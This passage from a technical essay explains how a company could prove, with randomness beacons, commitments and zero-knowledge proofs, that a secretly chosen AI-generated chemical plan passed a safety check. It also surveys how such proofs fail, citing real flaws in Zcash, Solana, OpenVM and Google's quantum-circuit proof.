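#### Where the random value comes from

A random draw run on the company's own computer would convince few outsiders. Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of a US lottery association who installed software on the computer that controlled the Hot Lotto draw and used what he learned to buy winning tickets.

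A randomness beacon is a public source that publishes unpredictable random values at stated times. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) describes an ideal beacon as one whose values nobody can predict or manipulate. The beacon drand approximates this by dividing the work among independent organisations called the League of Entropy. drand's *quicknet is live* (2023) reports 23 nodes in the network. In each round, every node produces part of a digital signature, and anyone can combine enough parts into the full signature. The hash of that signature is the random value.

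Each round has only one valid signature, so the nodes can't try several and keep the one they like. They could predict future values only if enough of them colluded to produce signatures early. According to drand's *security model*, the beacon also needs a minimum number of nodes to be honest and online.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also runs a beacon. Kroll and colleagues report that some people distrust it, because NIST once standardised a random number generator in which the National Security Agency had very likely created a back door.

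The company could hash values from both beacons together, so that outsiders need to trust only one of them. But a dishonest operator whose beacon published second could choose its value after seeing the first. The NIST format addresses this by requiring each output to include a commitment to the random bits in the next one.

#### Computing the index

The index i can be computed as follows, where H is a hash function:

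i = 1 + (H(R, B) mod N)

With N = 1,000, "mod N" keeps the last three digits of the hash written in decimal. If those digits are 416, the draw selects plan 417.

Brandão (2021), in *Randomness Beacon Applications*, points out that a public audit needs a precisely specified deterministic process as well as random values. The company must therefore fix the formula, the hash function, the beacon and the round in advance. If it could decide afterwards whether to use the first three digits or the last three, it would have two chances to get its favourite plan.

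The number of possible hash values must also be much larger than N, the number of plans. If N is 1,000, a 10-bit hash gives a number from 0 to 1,023, so the remainders 0 to 23 after division by N can each arise in two ways, and plans 1 to 24 are twice as likely to be chosen as the others. With a 256-bit hash, the difference is less than one part in 10<sup>74</sup>.

#### Connecting the plan to the index

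The auditor can use a commitment's path to the root to check that it is number 417. The method in *PrivaDE* (2025), a paper on marketplaces for private data, records whether the path goes left or right at each level of the tree. Read from the root down, the ten turns give the commitment's position in binary, with 0 for left and 1 for right. Positions are counted from zero, so plan 417 is at position 416, or 0110100000. The company can't present plan 418 as plan 417, because the last turn in plan 418's path is different.

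If the index is public, the laboratory could work from the original commitment c<sub>417</sub>. A fresh commitment c* to the same plan is useful if the laboratory's equipment needs a separate record, and essential if the index is secret.

Pedersen commitments make the link easy to prove. Suppose v is a number that identifies the plan, such as its hash. The two commitments are then

c<sub>417</sub> = g<sup>v</sup>h<sup>r</sup> and c* = g<sup>v</sup>h<sup>r*</sup>

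Dividing the first commitment by the second leaves h<sup>r−r*</sup>, because the parts that contain v cancel. The company uses Schnorr's protocol to prove that it knows the exponent r − r*. If c* committed to a different plan, a power of g would remain, and the company could not feasibly write the result as a power of h alone.

### When to hide the index

Outsiders learn nothing from the number 417 alone if the company shuffles its plans before committing to them. But they may already know other facts about plan 417, such as which laboratory tested it or that the company could not prove it met a stricter temperature limit. If the company draws from the same set several times, outsiders can also tell from the public indexes when it reuses a plan.

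*Tyche* (2024) deals with a similar problem in lotteries, using zero-knowledge proofs to stop observers from linking an entry to its buyer.

Anyone can compute i from the formula above because R and B are public. To hide i, the company can add a secret shift s between 0 and 999, which it commits to along with the root. The formula then gives a public number j, and the chosen plan is number j + s, or j + s − 1,000 if the sum is above 1,000. For example, if j = 417 and s = 900, the sum is 1,317 and the laboratory uses plan 317.

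The draw is fair whatever shift s the company picks, because every value of j is equally likely and the company must fix s before it knows j. Kroll and colleagues likewise suggest including a random value that the organiser chooses and may keep secret.

The final proof now has to show four things without revealing i or s:

- The shift is the one the company committed to before the draw.
- i = j + s − 1,000b, where b is 0 or 1 and i is between 1 and 1,000.
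- A path leads from the commitment at position i to the root R.
- That commitment and the fresh commitment c* hold the same plan.

The company should also prove before the draw that s is in the right range. With s = 1,500, half the values of j would not lead to any plan, which would give the company an excuse to redraw.

To hide the path, the proof has to include its ten hashes. The content hash in the proof-of-authorship system described earlier took 25,153 constraints. If each of the ten hashes took the same number, together they would need about 250,000 constraints, which would take about six seconds at the rate Kothapalli and colleagues measured for Nova's final proof.

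### Filling the set with near-copies

Suppose the company makes 500 versions of its favourite recipe that differ only in their stirring times, and adds 500 other plans. All 1,000 pass the safety verifier, but a perfectly random draw will still pick a version of the favourite half the time.

The company could be required to prove that all its plans are different. For example, it could secretly sort the plans by their hashes and prove that each hash is larger than the one before, which takes 999 comparisons. This would catch exact copies, which have equal hashes, but not near-copies, since a recipe that stirs for 301 seconds has a completely different hash from one that stirs for 302.

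A public rule that compares only each recipe's main reagents and sequence of reactions would be better. It could allow at most ten plans that match on both, so the draw would pick the favourite or one of its variations at most 1% of the time. The rule could instead require a minimum difference between any two plans, but checking this directly would mean comparing 499,500 pairs.

Both rules depend on someone's judgement about which differences matter. The company might replace one solvent with another and get a new core for essentially the same recipe. A stricter rule would catch this but might also exclude useful alternatives.

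Kroll and colleagues describe a related problem in the visa lottery. The organiser could add entries that belong to no real applicant and, if one won, give the place to anyone. Proving that the list contains only genuine entries is difficult.

A random sample has the same limitation. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) present NoCherry, a protocol for auditing secret data, in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*. The owner commits to every item, and a drand value published later selects the ones the owner must reveal. They state that the protocol proves facts only about the committed items, and that an outside process must establish whether those are the right ones.

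### Discarding unwanted draws

The company could also prepare 1,000 versions of the same set and publish only the one that gives the result it wants. Changing a single random string changes one commitment and therefore the root, so each version has its own draw. The chance that one particular plan wins at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63%

With 5,000 versions, the chance of success is more than 99%. The company can use the same beacon value for all of them, so it doesn't have to wait for new values. If it made only one attempt per value, 1,000 attempts would take 50 minutes with a new drand value every three seconds.

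Cheating would be even easier if the formula for the index left out the root. The company could then prepare 1,000 lists, each with its favourite plan in a different position, and one of them would be certain to have the favourite at the drawn index.

Discarding even a few attempts can also make an audit by sampling unreliable. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, ten of 1,000 items are bad and the owner must reveal 100 items chosen at random. The sample has a 35% chance of containing no bad items. If the owner can secretly draw five samples and show the best one, that chance rises to 88%.

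#### One name, one draw

NoCherry prevents this by giving each audit an agreed name, such as "reactor 2, batch 14". The company must register its commitment with several independent servers, and an honest server rejects a second commitment under the same name. The auditor requires a receipt from every server on an agreed list, so one honest server is enough to block a second attempt.

The company might still see a disappointing draw, claim that a server failed, and ask to start again under another name. That excuse would be believable. Karamuk and colleagues tested two timing methods, and even with the more reliable one, 14 of 140 attempts did not reach all three servers in time, although these failures occurred only when they added long delays. After the draw, the auditor therefore queries each server directly for what it registered under the old name. If the company registered a commitment,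 it has to complete that audit or fail it. However, a real fault at one server can also make an honest company fail.

*Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. If someone posts several records of a random draw on a blockchain, the person checking them takes the first one posted after a time chosen in advance.

These rules apply only within one name or one request, so the company could get around them by setting up a subsidiary with a new signing key, or by cancelling batch 14 and calling the next attempt batch 15. To prevent this, a regulator would have to issue the names, link them to real companies and count cancelled batches.

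Kroll and colleagues warn of another way to select a favorable result. If the company used one beacon value for ten reactors and could decide afterwards which result belonged to which reactor, it could give the most important reactor the result it liked best. Including each reactor's name in the hash prevents this if the company fixes the names before the draw.

### Committing after the value is known

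If the company can see B before it commits, it can choose the outcome. It puts its favourite plan anywhere in the list and computes the index. If the index selects a different plan, the company changes one random string and tries again. Each try has a one in 1,000 chance of success and requires only about a dozen hashes, so an ordinary computer would usually succeed in a fraction of a second. The company would then make the proofs and claim that it had published the root earlier.

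Outsiders therefore need reliable evidence of when the company committed. In NoCherry, the company signs the number of the current drand round along with its commitment. The draw uses the value from two rounds later, and each server must reject a commitment that arrives less than a second before that value is due. The company thus has between two and five seconds to get its commitment to the servers.

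Karamuk and colleagues made 1,890 submissions to three servers, many with deliberate delays. The servers accepted 807, all of which used the correct round. Committing to 100,000 items took 200 milliseconds on a laptop. The servers ran locally, so the tests did not measure internet delays.

A dishonest server could backdate a receipt. The signed round number does not prevent this, because anyone can calculate the number of any past or future round. The auditor has to require receipts from several servers and trust that at least one recorded the time honestly.

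The chemical company has much more time. It could publish the root in a newspaper or official gazette days before the draw, as Kroll and colleagues suggest for commitments in general. The proofs may take days anyway.

Publishing early does not help if the beacon's operators tell the company a future value. Yeoh and colleagues propose a source of randomness whose values even its operator could not prepare beforehand. The latest block of a blockchain determines a set of random circuits, and a quantum computer must run them and return the results before a deadline. An ordinary computer would take too long to imitate those results. Checking the results takes a lot of computation, though, so using several independent beacons may be more practical for now.

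### Draws with unequal odds

A quantilizer draws only from the highest-scoring fraction of the plans. If that fraction is 1% and the score is predicted yield, the company draws from the ten of its 1,000 plans with the highest predicted yields. It must then also prove that these are the top ten and that all 1,000 plans came from the stated base distribution. Nobody appears to have published a proof system for such a draw.

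#### Proving the ranking

Consider five plans with secret scores, of which the top two can win:

| Plan | Score | Marked as top two | Marks so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 93 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 80 | 0 | 2 |

The company commits to a cut-off of 88 and to everything in the last three columns. It proves that every marked plan scores at least 88, every unmarked plan scores at most 87, and exactly two plans are marked. The public draw then gives 1 or 2. If it gives 2, the winner is plan 4, the marked plan where the count reaches 2. The auditor doesn't learn the winning plan's number or score. Ties need a rule fixed in advance, such as preferring the plan with the lower number.

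For 1,000 plans with 20-bit scores, these comparisons would need roughly 20,000 constraints, fewer than the single content hash mentioned above. Proving that the scores are correct would take most of the computation, because the company has to run its yield prediction for all 1,000 plans inside the proof.

The company can give plans unequal odds by assigning each one a range of numbers. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, plan 1 wins on 1 to 5, plan 2 on 6 to 8, and plan 3 on 9 and 10. If the draw gives 7, the company proves that 7 falls within the winning plan's range without revealing the weights.

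A correct ranking can make the draw riskier. In the earlier example, five of the 1,000 plans exploited a gap in the specification. If all five are in the top ten, the chance of drawing one rises from 0.5% to 50%. This hundredfold increase over the base distribution is the largest possible for a quantilizer with a fraction of 1%.

#### Proving where the plans came from

The finished list is enough to check the ranking, but it doesn't show how the company made the list. Suppose the base distribution gives a million recipes equal chances. Every possible sequence of 1,000 recipes is then equally likely, including one the company picked by hand. Statistical tests might expose a clumsy selection but could not rule out a careful one.

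The company therefore has to prove how it generated the plans. It could do this in the following order:

1. It commits to the AI system, its instructions, its settings and a secret random key.
2. It waits for a beacon value and combines it with the key to make a seed.
3. It uses the seed for every random choice the AI system makes, and commits to all the plans in the order they appear.
4. It proves that the committed AI system produced those plans from that seed.
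5. It proves that the plans passed, then uses a second beacon value for the draw.

The key keeps the plans secret. If there were no key, anyone with a copy of the AI system could use the public beacon value to generate the same 1,000 recipes. The company can't choose a key that produces the results it wants, because it commits to the key before it knows the beacon value.

Step 4 takes the longest. Even with GPT-2, which is far too weak to design recipes, it would take about two days at DeepProve's rate. A capable model would be much larger, and the proof would also have to cover the failed proposals.

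If the base distribution is "proposals that pass", the company should keep the first 1,000 that pass and skip only those that fail. But the company could skip a safe plan it disliked by withholding the plan's certificate. To prevent this, the rule could specify a fixed search for certificates and require the company to prove, for each skipped plan, that the search found none. The proof must then include the search, which loses much of the benefit of using certificates.

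Yeoh and colleagues offer the closest published method, a protocol that produces a sample from a stated distribution with a record that anyone can check. It starts with uniform random values and uses rejection sampling, which discards some values so that the rest follow the required distribution. This would be impractical for whole recipes, because almost every random string of words is nonsense. The company would have to choose one word at a time using the probabilities from its AI system, so it would again need a proof of what the AI system calculated.

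A base distribution such as "recipes a careful chemist might plausibly try" is even harder, because no program defines it. The company could use real proposals from chemists and have each chemist sign their own, but it would have to show that it had included all of them.

### Checking what the laboratory carries out

The proof shows that c* holds the plan the draw selected, but the laboratory could still load a different file into its equipment. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar failure in US elections, where officials often used updated voting software instead of the certified versions because they wanted new features or corrections.

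The laboratory's control software can check the file before starting a run. The company gives the software the plan and the random string, and the software recomputes c*. If the result doesn't match, the run doesn't start. Once a run starts, the equipment can sign a record of each step, including the quantities it added and the temperatures it measured.

Publishing the record would reveal the recipe, but the company can commit to the record and prove in zero knowledge that it matches the plan. Real measurements never match a plan exactly, so the rule needs tolerances. If the plan calls for 65 °C and the tolerance is 0.5 °C, a reading of 64.8 °C passes and one of 66 °C fails. Each check is a simple comparison, like checking that a trading order is under its limit.

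Someone still has to inspect the laboratory. An employee could put the wrong chemical in a labelled bottle, or change the control software so that it signs false readings. The laboratory could also carry out plan 417 as recorded while using another, unrecorded vessel to carry out the company's favourite plan. An inspector could look for such a vessel, compare chemical deliveries with the amounts in the signed record, and test a sample of the product, but would then learn part of the recipe.

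## How a false proof can be accepted

The proofs described so far rest on mathematical arguments that a cheating company would almost certainly fail. Those arguments assume the software is correct, but the software an auditor relies on may contain mistakes. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) lists 141 flaws in the software for SNARKs, a family of short proofs that includes Groth16, and reports that 124 of them could let a prover convince an auditor of a false statement.

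| Layer | Its job in the chemical example | Flaws | Flaws that break soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | Express the safety verifier's program as equations | 99 | 94 |
| Compiler | Puts the equations into the form the proof system needs | 6 | 2 |
| Proof system | Generates the public values, makes the proof and checks it | 23 | 17 |
| Surrounding software | Gives the proof system the right commitments and settings | 13 | 11 |

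The flaws come from public reports between 2018 and 2024. Chaliasos and colleagues warn that such reports may over-represent errors that are easy to detect, so the table is only a rough guide to where errors occur.

### One missing equation

Of the 99 flaws in constraints, 95 involved too few constraints. In the toy plan, the three heat settings of 40, 35 and 38 added up to 113, which exceeded the limit of 100 and left a slack s of −13. The plan failed because the equation b² − b = 0 forced each of the seven bits of s to be 0 or 1. Without that constraint, this dangerous plan could have passed.

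If the programmer forgets the equation for the first bit, b<sub>0</sub>, the company can set b<sub>0</sub> to −13 and the other six bits to 0. The slack is then −13, the sum is 113 − 13 = 100, and the remaining 32 equations all hold, so the auditor accepts the proof for a plan that exceeds the limit.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the error. If a tester enters a safe plan, the software fills in the correct bits and the proof succeeds, but if they enter the dangerous plan, the software detects that −13 doesn't fit into seven bits and stops. A tester would see the error only by replacing the software's values with false ones and finding that the equations still hold.

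Programmers also have a good reason to keep calculations out of the constraints. *Formally Verifying Noir Zero Knowledge Programs with NAVe* (Antonino and Jain, 2026) gives the example of calculating 1/x in Noir, a programming language for zero-knowledge proofs. Doing the whole calculation in constraints takes 379 of them. If the prover calculates the answer separately and the constraints only check that it gives 1 when multiplied by x, two are enough. But if the programmer forgets that check, the prover can enter any answer.

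In May 2026, the security engineer Taylor Hornby found a missing constraint in Zcash, a digital currency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep payments private. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026) identifies it as a copy constraint, an equation that forces two places in a calculation to hold the same value. According to *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026), the flaw would have let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit coins. It had been present for four years when Hornby found it with help from Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, a day after the model's release.

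The chemical company's proof needs a copy constraint too, to tie the plan that the safety verifier checks to the plan in the commitment.

### Nobody can look at the plans

If the company published its plans, anyone could add 40, 35 and 38 and see that the proof was wrong, but while the plans are hidden, a false proof looks just like a true one. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone exploited the Zcash flaw, since few people had the skill to find it. But they acknowledge that, because of the currency's privacy, cryptography alone cannot establish that nobody did.

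A currency has totals that people can check. Wilcox and colleagues propose moving all the coins to a new part of the system and counting them as they leave the old one, which could reveal whether there are too many. Hidden plans have no such total. The laboratory might notice overheating when it carried out one plan, but it would never try the other 999.

However, once someone has repaired the flaw, the auditor can ask the company for a new proof about the old Merkle root. The company still has the plans, the random strings and the safety certificates, and its published commitments bind it to the same plans. Repeating the proof takes an honest company only computing time, but a company with a failing plan can't produce it. That failure may come too late to stop the laboratory from carrying out a dangerous plan, though it would expose the cheating.

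### Correct proofs about faulty programs

The company could use a zero-knowledge virtual machine instead of writing constraints by hand. This is a simulated processor with ready-made constraints for each instruction, so the safety verifier can be an ordinary program. An error in an instruction's constraints affects every program that uses that instruction.

*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes such an error in OpenVM, a virtual machine. OpenVM splits certain numbers up to 4,095 into a lower part from 0 to 255 and an upper part from 0 to 15, so 4,095 is 255 + 15 × 256. The constraints did not enforce the upper part's limit of 15, so a cheating prover could use 31 instead and turn 4,095 into 255 + 31 × 256 = 8,191.

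Their testing tool runs programs that reach awkward cases like this one, changes the recorded values at that step, and checks whether the constraints still accept them. It detected 25 of 37 known flaws in six virtual machines, while an earlier tool detected five. It also found 14 new flaws, which the developers have since fixed.

#### Google's secret circuit

The safety verifier's own program can also contain errors. The closest real parallel to the company's hidden plans is a set of quantum circuits (sequences of operations for a quantum computer) designed by Google's quantum computing group. The circuits would help break the elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains why the group kept the circuits secret. The group published a hash of each circuit and a zero-knowledge proof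 that a public program had accepted it. The program simulated the circuit on about 9,000 random inputs and checked its size.

Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits produced a false proof with better figures than Google's. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that Google's program did not check that the secret circuit was in a valid format, so a malformed operation could run without being counted. The program also accepted operations that no quantum computer could perform. The false proof gave a count of zero Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive type of operation, while Google's circuits needed at least 2.1 million. It passed Google's original check, and nobody could have distinguished it from a proof about a real breakthrough.

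Google has fixed the program, and the false proof does not cast doubt on Google's scientific results. The virtual machine, SP1, correctly proved that a faulty program accepted the circuit. SP1 has also had flaws of its own. Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports that SP1's proof-checking code did not always enforce a flag meant to confirm that a program had run to the end.

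The chemical company would need to design its safety verifier as if every plan were an attempt to deceive, so that it rejects negative quantities, unknown reagent codes and anything else that breaks the format. Such checks make proofs slower to produce, and Trail of Bits suspects Google left some out for this reason. Trail of Bits also says it could find the errors only because Google had published the program and clear instructions for using it. This is another reason for the chemical company to publish its verifier.

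### Errors in the set-up

Groth16 needs the same kind of set-up as the KZG commitments described earlier. Anyone who keeps the secret numbers from the set-up can forge proofs, so the company must not run it alone. Developers often hold a ceremony in which several people each contribute a secret number and are then supposed to destroy it. The set-up is safe if at least one of them destroys their number.

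Zcash held such a ceremony for its launch in 2016, but the procedure was flawed. According to the Electric Coin Company (2019), which developed Zcash, the procedure generated extra values that honest provers did not need. A cheating prover could use them to turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another. The software users downloaded left these values out, but they remained in the ceremony's public record.

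Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company, found the flaw in March 2018. He and three colleagues kept it secret for almost eight months. They took down the record of the ceremony, claimed it had disappeared by accident, and moved Zcash to Groth16 in October. The flawed procedure came from a 2014 paper that had no security proof of its own and relied on its similarity to an earlier system. A researcher who analysed the paper in 2015 found a different mistake but missed this one.

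Transparent proof systems have no secret numbers in their set-up, so no set-up secret can leak. Nova, the folding system described earlier, is one of them. Chaliasos and colleagues note that transparent proofs take longer to check. This matters for blockchains, which check huge numbers of proofs, but the chemical company has only a few auditors and one set of plans, so it could easily accept slower checks.

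### The Fiat–Shamir transform

Many proofs depend on the auditor choosing a random challenge after the company has committed to its values. The Fiat–Shamir transform lets the company produce such a proof without a live auditor. The company hashes the statement being proved together with everything it has committed to so far, and uses the result as the challenge. It can't know the challenge before it fixes those values, and anyone can recompute the hash later.

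The company can now make many attempts in private. In the example of the three chemical cabinets, a cheating company had about a one in 800 million chance of passing 400 rounds. That chance is negligible with a live auditor, but a computer could generate false proofs until one passed. Reducing the chance to one in 2<sup>128</sup>, a common target, would take about 1,730 rounds.

The hash also has to include every value the company chooses before the challenge. In the earlier folding example, a false "bit" passed only if the company's value T equaled 2 + 6ρ, where ρ was the random challenge. If the hash includes the commitment to T, every change to T also changes ρ, and the company has almost no chance of making T equal 2 + 6ρ. If a programmer leaves the commitment out, the company can calculate ρ first and then set T to 2 + 6ρ.

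The Solana blockchain's program for checking proofs about encrypted balances had two errors of this type in 2025. Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) on the April flaw reports that several values were left out of the hash, although auditors had reviewed the program. An attacker could have created unlimited tokens of certain kinds. The developers fixed the program within days, but in June a researcher at the security firm zkSecurity reported that it also failed to hash one of the challenges, which the prover chooses itself in the type of proof affected. A second Solana Foundation *Post Mortem* (2025) says the developers then switched the whole program off for further audits. No one is known to have exploited either flaw.

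#### When the transform fails without a programming error

The usual security argument for the transform treats the hash function's outputs as completely random. Real hash functions are fixed public programs, and researchers had already invented artificial protocols in which this difference allows false proofs. But *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard protocol based on GKR, the method used earlier to prove a neural network's calculations.

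The attack relies on a specially designed calculation that includes the hash function. Khovratovich and colleagues show that an attacker can rewrite any program so that it gives the same results but also lets a false result be proved. An auditor who tested only what the program does would therefore not notice the change.

In his blog post *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier calls the situations in which the attack works highly contrived and doubts that it will lead to practical attacks. To use the attack, the chemical company would have to get its own specially written safety verifier or neural network approved. A regulator can make that much harder by writing the program itself or having someone independent write it.

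### What the available defences cover

Security audits found 101 of the 141 flaws that Chaliasos and colleagues collected. But people can overlook a missing equation among thousands, as Solana's auditors and the many experts who studied Zcash did.

A formal check can search for missing constraints systematically. Antonino and Jain's NAVe, a tool for Noir programs, translates the constraints and the intended rule into formal logic. A solver then looks for values that satisfy the constraints but break the rule. The solver could return 40, 35 and 38 with b<sub>0</sub> = −13 for the toy plan without the equation for b<sub>0</sub>. It could prove that no dangerous plan satisfies the constraints once the equation is restored.

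NAVe cannot yet handle the company's full program, which needs a range check for every quantity and a hash for every commitment. Noir has 14 built-in functions for tasks such as these, but NAVe supports only range checks, and they can slow it down considerably. NAVe also doesn't examine the proof system or its set-up, and it wouldn't catch an error in the intended rule.

The program that checks the final proof must also be verified. Nethermind's *We Verified the Verifier* (2025) reports a machine-checked proof that the checking program of ZKsync, a system for processing Ethereum transactions, matches its mathematical model. The work took about two and a half months. A similar project could have exposed Solana's missing values, if the model had included them. But Nethermind did not prove that the model is sound, so this approach would not have caught the error in the 2014 paper behind Zcash.

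The company could also prove the same statement with two independent proof systems. A dangerous plan would then have to get past both, which would protect the auditor against a bad set-up or a faulty checking program in either one. Both proofs must refer to the same published commitments, and different teams should translate the safety verifier into constraints, because any gap in a shared translation would affect both proofs. The company would have to do the proving work twice, and its secrets would be at greater risk, since a leak from either system would be enough to expose a plan.

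### Secrets that must last for decades

Only three of the 141 flaws affected zero knowledge, but if someone has already used one to learn a recipe, the company can't undo the leak the way it can replace a false proof. If a recipe would still be dangerous in 2060, the commitments and proofs published today have to keep it secret until then, because anyone can save copies and try to extract the recipe later with better computers.

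Quantum computers are the best-known future threat. They could find the secret exponents on which elliptic-curve cryptography depends. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* estimates that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a Bitcoin key in about nine minutes, though no existing machine can do this yet.

#### Which commitments would still hide a plan

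Suppose the company makes a Pedersen commitment g<sup>v</sup>h<sup>r</sup> to a temperature of v = 65 °C, with the random number r = 2. Years later, an outsider uses a quantum computer to find that h = g<sup>5</sup> and that the commitment equals g<sup>75</sup>. The outsider learns only that v + 5r = 75. In arithmetic with remainders, every temperature satisfies that equation for some r, so the commitment reveals nothing about the temperature, no matter how much computing power the outsider has. Cryptographers call such a commitment perfectly hiding.

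However, the commitment would no longer bind a company with access to the quantum computer, which could claim that the temperature was 70, because 70 + 5 × 1 is also 75.

An ElGamal commitment publishes g<sup>r</sup> as well. Only one pair of numbers then fits, so the company can never change the temperature. But the quantum computer could find r = 2 and work out that v = 65. This commitment is computationally hiding, so it keeps the secret only as long as nobody has enough computing power. Google's paper warns that some privacy on Zcash and Monero will similarly be lost retroactively.

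No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If several values fit the same commitment, a prover with unlimited computing power can open it to a value other than the one originally committed. If only one value fits, a verifier with unlimited computing power can find it.

Hash commitments usually offer only computational protection for both properties, but no known quantum attack breaks either. Guessing a 256-bit random string would still take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps on a quantum computer. Hash commitments are therefore a sensible choice for the candidate set. If the company fears that someone may eventually find a better attack on the hash function, it could use Pedersen commitments and accept that they may stop being binding.

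#### Old proofs and new proofs

*Geometry- and Topology-Informed Quantum Computing* (2026) says a zero-knowledge system is secure against quantum computers if soundness holds when the prover has one and zero knowledge holds when the auditor has one. Groth16 fails the first condition, because a quantum computer could recover the secret numbers from its set-up and forge new proofs. Old proofs would still hide the plans, because Groth16's zero-knowledge property doesn't depend on limited computing power. Google's published proof is a Groth16 proof, so the kind of quantum computer the group warns about could forge one like it.

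A Groth16 proof that the company published before quantum computers could forge one would remain good evidence, as long as outsiders could confirm its date. The company should therefore record when it published the proof as carefully as it records the time of its Merkle root. For later proofs, auditors could require a system based on hash functions.

The company also has to protect the plans when it sends them to the laboratory. If the encryption relies on elliptic curves, someone could record the encrypted files today and decrypt them decades later. That would expose the plans even if the commitments and proofs still revealed nothing about them.

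## Keeping plans sealed until an audit

The company could skip most of this cryptography by sealing its plans and showing them to an inspector later. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev et al., 2026) proposes a framework of this kind, called proof-carrying output. It extends proof-carrying code, a 1990s idea in which a program's author attaches a proof that the program obeys a safety rule, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. In the new framework, an AI system attaches a proof to its answer, and outsiders see the proof only if they audit the answer.

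### How proof-carrying output works

A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ that a program can check. Given signed inputs x and an answer y, φ(x, y) = 1 means that the answer complies. Whoever uses the AI system then follows these steps:

1. The AI system returns an answer with a machine-checkable proof that it complies.
2. An independent validator checks the proof.
3. The user commits to the query, the specification, the answer, the proof, the validator's version and the time, and records the commitment in a log that nobody can alter afterwards.
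4. The user acts on the answer.
5. The user reveals the proof only if there is an audit.

The three case studies cover tax calculation, self-driving cars and recommendation systems. To illustrate the first with made-up numbers, suppose the tax is 20% of income above 10,000. An employer signs a statement that someone earned 45,000, and the AI system outputs a tax of 7,000. The proof subtracts 10,000 from the income, multiplies the remaining 35,000 by 0.2 and gets 7,000 too. If the system had output 6,000, no valid proof would exist.

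Two years later, the tax office asks to see the record. The taxpayer opens the commitment, and the office checks it against the log and reruns the validator. The taxpayer can't substitute a different income statement or claim to have used another answer. Recording the validator's version matters too, because the rate may have changed since then. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) takes a similar precaution with zero-knowledge audits by tying every proof to a hash of the compiled check, including any network weights and lookup tables.

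The proof would still be valid if the employer had signed a false statement. Avni and colleagues leave three things out of scope: whether the inputs are authentic, whether the specification is right, and free-form prose. The rule must also be expressible in one of two formal languages. The first is logic about limited collections, which allows "every ingredient in this recipe" but not "every possible molecule". The second is signal temporal logic, which describes quantities that change over a limited time. "The vessel stays below 80 °C for the first 3,000 seconds" would qualify, so the chemical company could probably use the framework for its temperature rule.

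The company would seal each plan together with its safety certificate and publish one Merkle root for all 1,000. The validator reads the plans directly, so nobody has to translate the validator's program into constraints. At the speed Karamuk and colleagues measured for commitments, sealing the set would take a few milliseconds, compared with the 1,000 machine-hours estimated earlier for zero-knowledge proofs at an hour each.

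### What outsiders know before the audit

Until someone opens the commitments, the log shows only that the company committed to some data by a certain time. That data could be 1,000 safe recipes, dangerous ones or blank pages. The company says that the validator accepted all 1,000 recipes, but outsiders can't confirm it.

*Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) distinguishes auditability, the ability to trace what happened and hold people accountable, from verifiability, the ability to confirm that a claim is true. Before the draw, a sealed log gives the neighbours auditability but not verifiability.

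| Design | What anyone can confirm before the draw | What still requires opening the plans |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed log | The company fixed something by a certain time | Whether the plans passed, and whether they make sense |
| Sealed log with a zero-knowledge proof | The company fixed 1,000 plans by a certain time, and all of them passed | Whether the plans make sense |
| Publication | The plans, the time and the result of every check | Nothing |

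A sealed log can still deter cheating. If a regulator audits one log in 20, a company that cares only about money will stay honest as long as the fine is more than 20 times what it could gain. That may be good enough for taxes, which a tax office can collect late with interest. It is less suitable for a chemical plan, because a later audit can't undo an accident. The regulator would also have to treat a commitment that the company can't open as a failed plan. Otherwise, a company with something to hide could claim to have lost its random strings.

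### Opening a random sample

An inspector could instead open some of the plans before the draw. The company publishes its root, a randomness beacon picks n positions, and the inspector runs the safety verifier on the plans at those positions. If b of the 1,000 plans would fail, the chance of missing all of them is

(1,000 − b)/1,000 × (999 − b)/999 × … , with n factors in total.

With a single bad plan, the chance of finding it is simply n/1,000, so a 95% chance requires opening 950 plans. Fewer openings are enough if there are more bad plans to find:

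| Bad plans among 1,000 | Openings for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 5 | 450 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 100 | 29 |

A sample is therefore a poor way to establish that every plan passed. It is more useful to someone who cares only about the plan that the laboratory uses. The company can get a failing plan into use only if the sample misses every failing plan and the draw then picks one of them. Adding more failing plans improves its odds in the draw but makes the sample more likely to include one. With 29 openings, the company does best with about 33 failing plans, which gives it about a 1.2% chance of success and about a 63% chance of being caught by the sample. With 100 openings, its best chance of success falls to about 0.35%.

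But the inspector learns every plan in the sample. Opening 29 plans to one person may be acceptable, but opening 950 would reveal nearly the whole set.

### Letting trusted hardware run the check

An enclave, a protected part of a computer, could check all 1,000 plans without an inspector. The company would run the safety verifier inside it, and the hardware would sign a statement of which program ran and its result.

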